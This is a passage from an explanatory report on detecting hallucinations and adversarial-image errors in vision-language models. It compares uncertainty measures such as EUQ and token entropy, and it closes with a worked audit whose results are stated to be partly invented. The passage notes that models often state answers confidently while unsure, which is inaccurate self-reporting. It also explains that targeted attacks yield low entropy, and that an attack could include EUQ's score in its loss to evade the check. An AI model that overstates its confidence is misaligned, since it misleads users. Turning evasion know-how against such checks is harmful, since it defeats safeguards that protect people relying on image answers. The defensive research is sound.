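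The method, EUQ, reads the vector that enters the model's last layer. It treats each entry as evidence for or against each token in the vocabulary and adds up the weights. A total weight of e becomes a degree of belief:

belief = 1 − exp(−e)

For example, if the evidence for "woman" has weights of 0.5 and 0.7, the belief in that word is 1 − exp(−1.2) = 0.70. If the evidence against it has a weight of 0.9, the opposing belief is 0.59. The product of the two beliefs, 0.41, measures the conflict over this one word. The full method also combines and normalises the evidence over the whole vocabulary, then averages the result over the answer's tokens.

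The team tested four open models on ordinary hallucinations and on images altered by two published attacks, ANDA and PGN. The table shows the average AUC in per cent for their two measures and four older ones. Here a high AUC means wrong answers usually get higher uncertainty scores than right ones.

| Measure | Hallucinations | Adversarial images |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict (EUQ) | 76.1 | 83.6 |
| Ignorance (EUQ) | 65.7 | 86.1 |
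| Token entropy | 74.2 | 67.4 |
| Token entropy, adjusted for length | 69.7 | 71.7 |
| Agreement among ten answers | 62.4 | 65.0 |
| Variation in meaning among ten answers | 62.9 | 63.6 |

On hallucinations, conflict is only slightly better than token entropy, a simpler measure. Ignorance has a larger advantage over token entropy on adversarial images, but this depends on the model. Ignorance reached 99.9% in one model but only 70.2% in InternVL2.5-8B, where token entropy reached 70.1%.

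The adversarial scores measure how well EUQ separates wrong answers from right ones on attacked images, not how well it separates attacked images from clean ones. The questions were also yes-or-no, so if most had the same correct answer, a measure that only distinguished "yes" from "no" could score close to 100%. A set with equal numbers of questions for each correct answer would rule this out.

Neither attack was designed to change attention or to evade EUQ, so these results can't show how well EUQ would detect the sink attack or an attack that includes EUQ's score in its loss. EUQ also needs the model's internal vectors, which users of a closed model can't see. It adds little computation, whereas generating ten answers takes about ten times as long as generating one.

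### Confidence under attack

Token entropy provides the best available evidence on token-level confidence under attack. After adjusting for length, a wrong answer had higher entropy than a right one about 72% of the time. So models were often less certain when an attack had made them wrong, but an operator who rejected only uncertain answers would still accept many wrong ones.

A targeted attack should be harder to detect this way, because it directly raises the probability of the false sentence. If the attacker lowers the average loss to 0.05 per token, each target token typically has a probability of about 95%. Low entropy is then a sign that the attack has worked. The sink attack has no target sentence, and its effect on confidence is unknown.

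There is less evidence on the confidence models report under attack. In the chest X-ray example from the GDA experiments, GPT-4.1 reported high confidence before and after the attack changed its diagnosis. A larger test would prompt models for a confidence percentage on the same photos before and after an attack and compare the percentages with accuracy.

A model's stated confidence can be unreliable even without an attack. Huang and colleagues added a "None of the above" option to their hallucination questions. Qwen2.5-VL chose it 0.27% of the time and InternVL2.5 never did, although they had answered 27% and 31% of the questions wrongly. Telling the models to choose it when unsure raised the rates only to about 5% and 0.5%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also describes a "surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated answers it was unsure about, though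 that finding isn't specific to images.

### Errors of vision and of language habit

A false answer may come from poor visual information, language habits, or both. Xu and colleagues argue that research has focused too much on language habits, especially for short answers, where little earlier text can mislead the model. In LLaVA-1.5, the average cosine similarity between the image and text vectors was 0.158 for correct answers and −0.122 for hallucinated ones.

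Adding noise to the image, lowering its resolution or using a weaker encoder reduced accuracy on POPE from 84.2% to between 73.9% and 82.2%, while a stronger encoder raised it to 86.4%. Visual quality therefore affects the error rate, but these results don't fully separate errors caused by poor visual input from errors caused by habit. A model that can barely detect an object may default to a habitual answer, and the resulting error then has both causes.

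Xu and colleagues also found that small perturbations could turn correct answers into hallucinations. They conclude that clean images often lie close to the boundary between the two. This result is weak evidence about ordinary errors, because attacks such as VMA can reverse answers on almost any photo.

Fine-tuning on pairs of clean and attacked images raised accuracy on POPE's hardest questions from 77.9% to 84.1% in LLaVA-1.5 and from 86.4% to 87.7% in Qwen2.5-VL. Precision and recall imply that the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL missed fewer objects (15% instead of 22%) but reported absent objects as present about twice as often (10% instead of 5%). For an auditor worried about invented objects, it would be worse than the original model despite its higher accuracy.

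Asking the same question without the image gives a rough indication of where a false answer came from. If the same false word appears both times, the model's language habits are enough to explain it. If the word appears only with the image, something in the image tokens must have contributed, but the cause could be an ordinary recognition error or an attack.

### An audit of one answer

Suppose a blind user asks LLaVA-1.5 about the attacked breakfast photo and gets the answer that a woman is sitting at the table. An auditor has the attacked photo and the model's weights but not the original photo. The results below are invented, except for InstructBLIP's description of a man, which Wang and colleagues reported.

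| Check | Result | What it supports | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask 20 times without the photo | "Man" 13 times, "woman" 4 times, no answer 3 times | Language habit alone would seldom produce this answer | Whether the photo shows a woman |
| Cover the person, then an equal area of wall | "Man", then "woman" | The answer depends on the pixels covering the person | Whether it depends on the person's appearance or on a perturbation |
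| Replace the person with a man from a clean photo | "Man" | The model can recognise a man in this setting | What the original person looks like |
| Ask about an enlarged crop in a new conversation | "Man" | At least one of the two answers is wrong | Which one |
| Read the attention map after removing sinks | Most image attention is on the person | The model attended to the relevant area | Whether the tokens there are accurate |
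| Check the probability of "woman" | 97% | The model strongly favoured the word | Whether the word is true |
| Measure conflict and ignorance with EUQ | Both higher than for most correct answers | The answer deserves a closer look | Whether the cause is an attack or a difficult photo |
| Ask InstructBLIP, which has a different encoder | A man | The answer depends on the model | Which model is right |

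The contradictions from the crop and from InstructBLIP are good reasons to withhold the answer, and the auditor could find both without LLaVA's weights. Even if every check had pointed to "woman", the answer could be wrong, because an attack may survive cropping and transfer to a second model. Someone who can see the photo has to look at it to settle the question.
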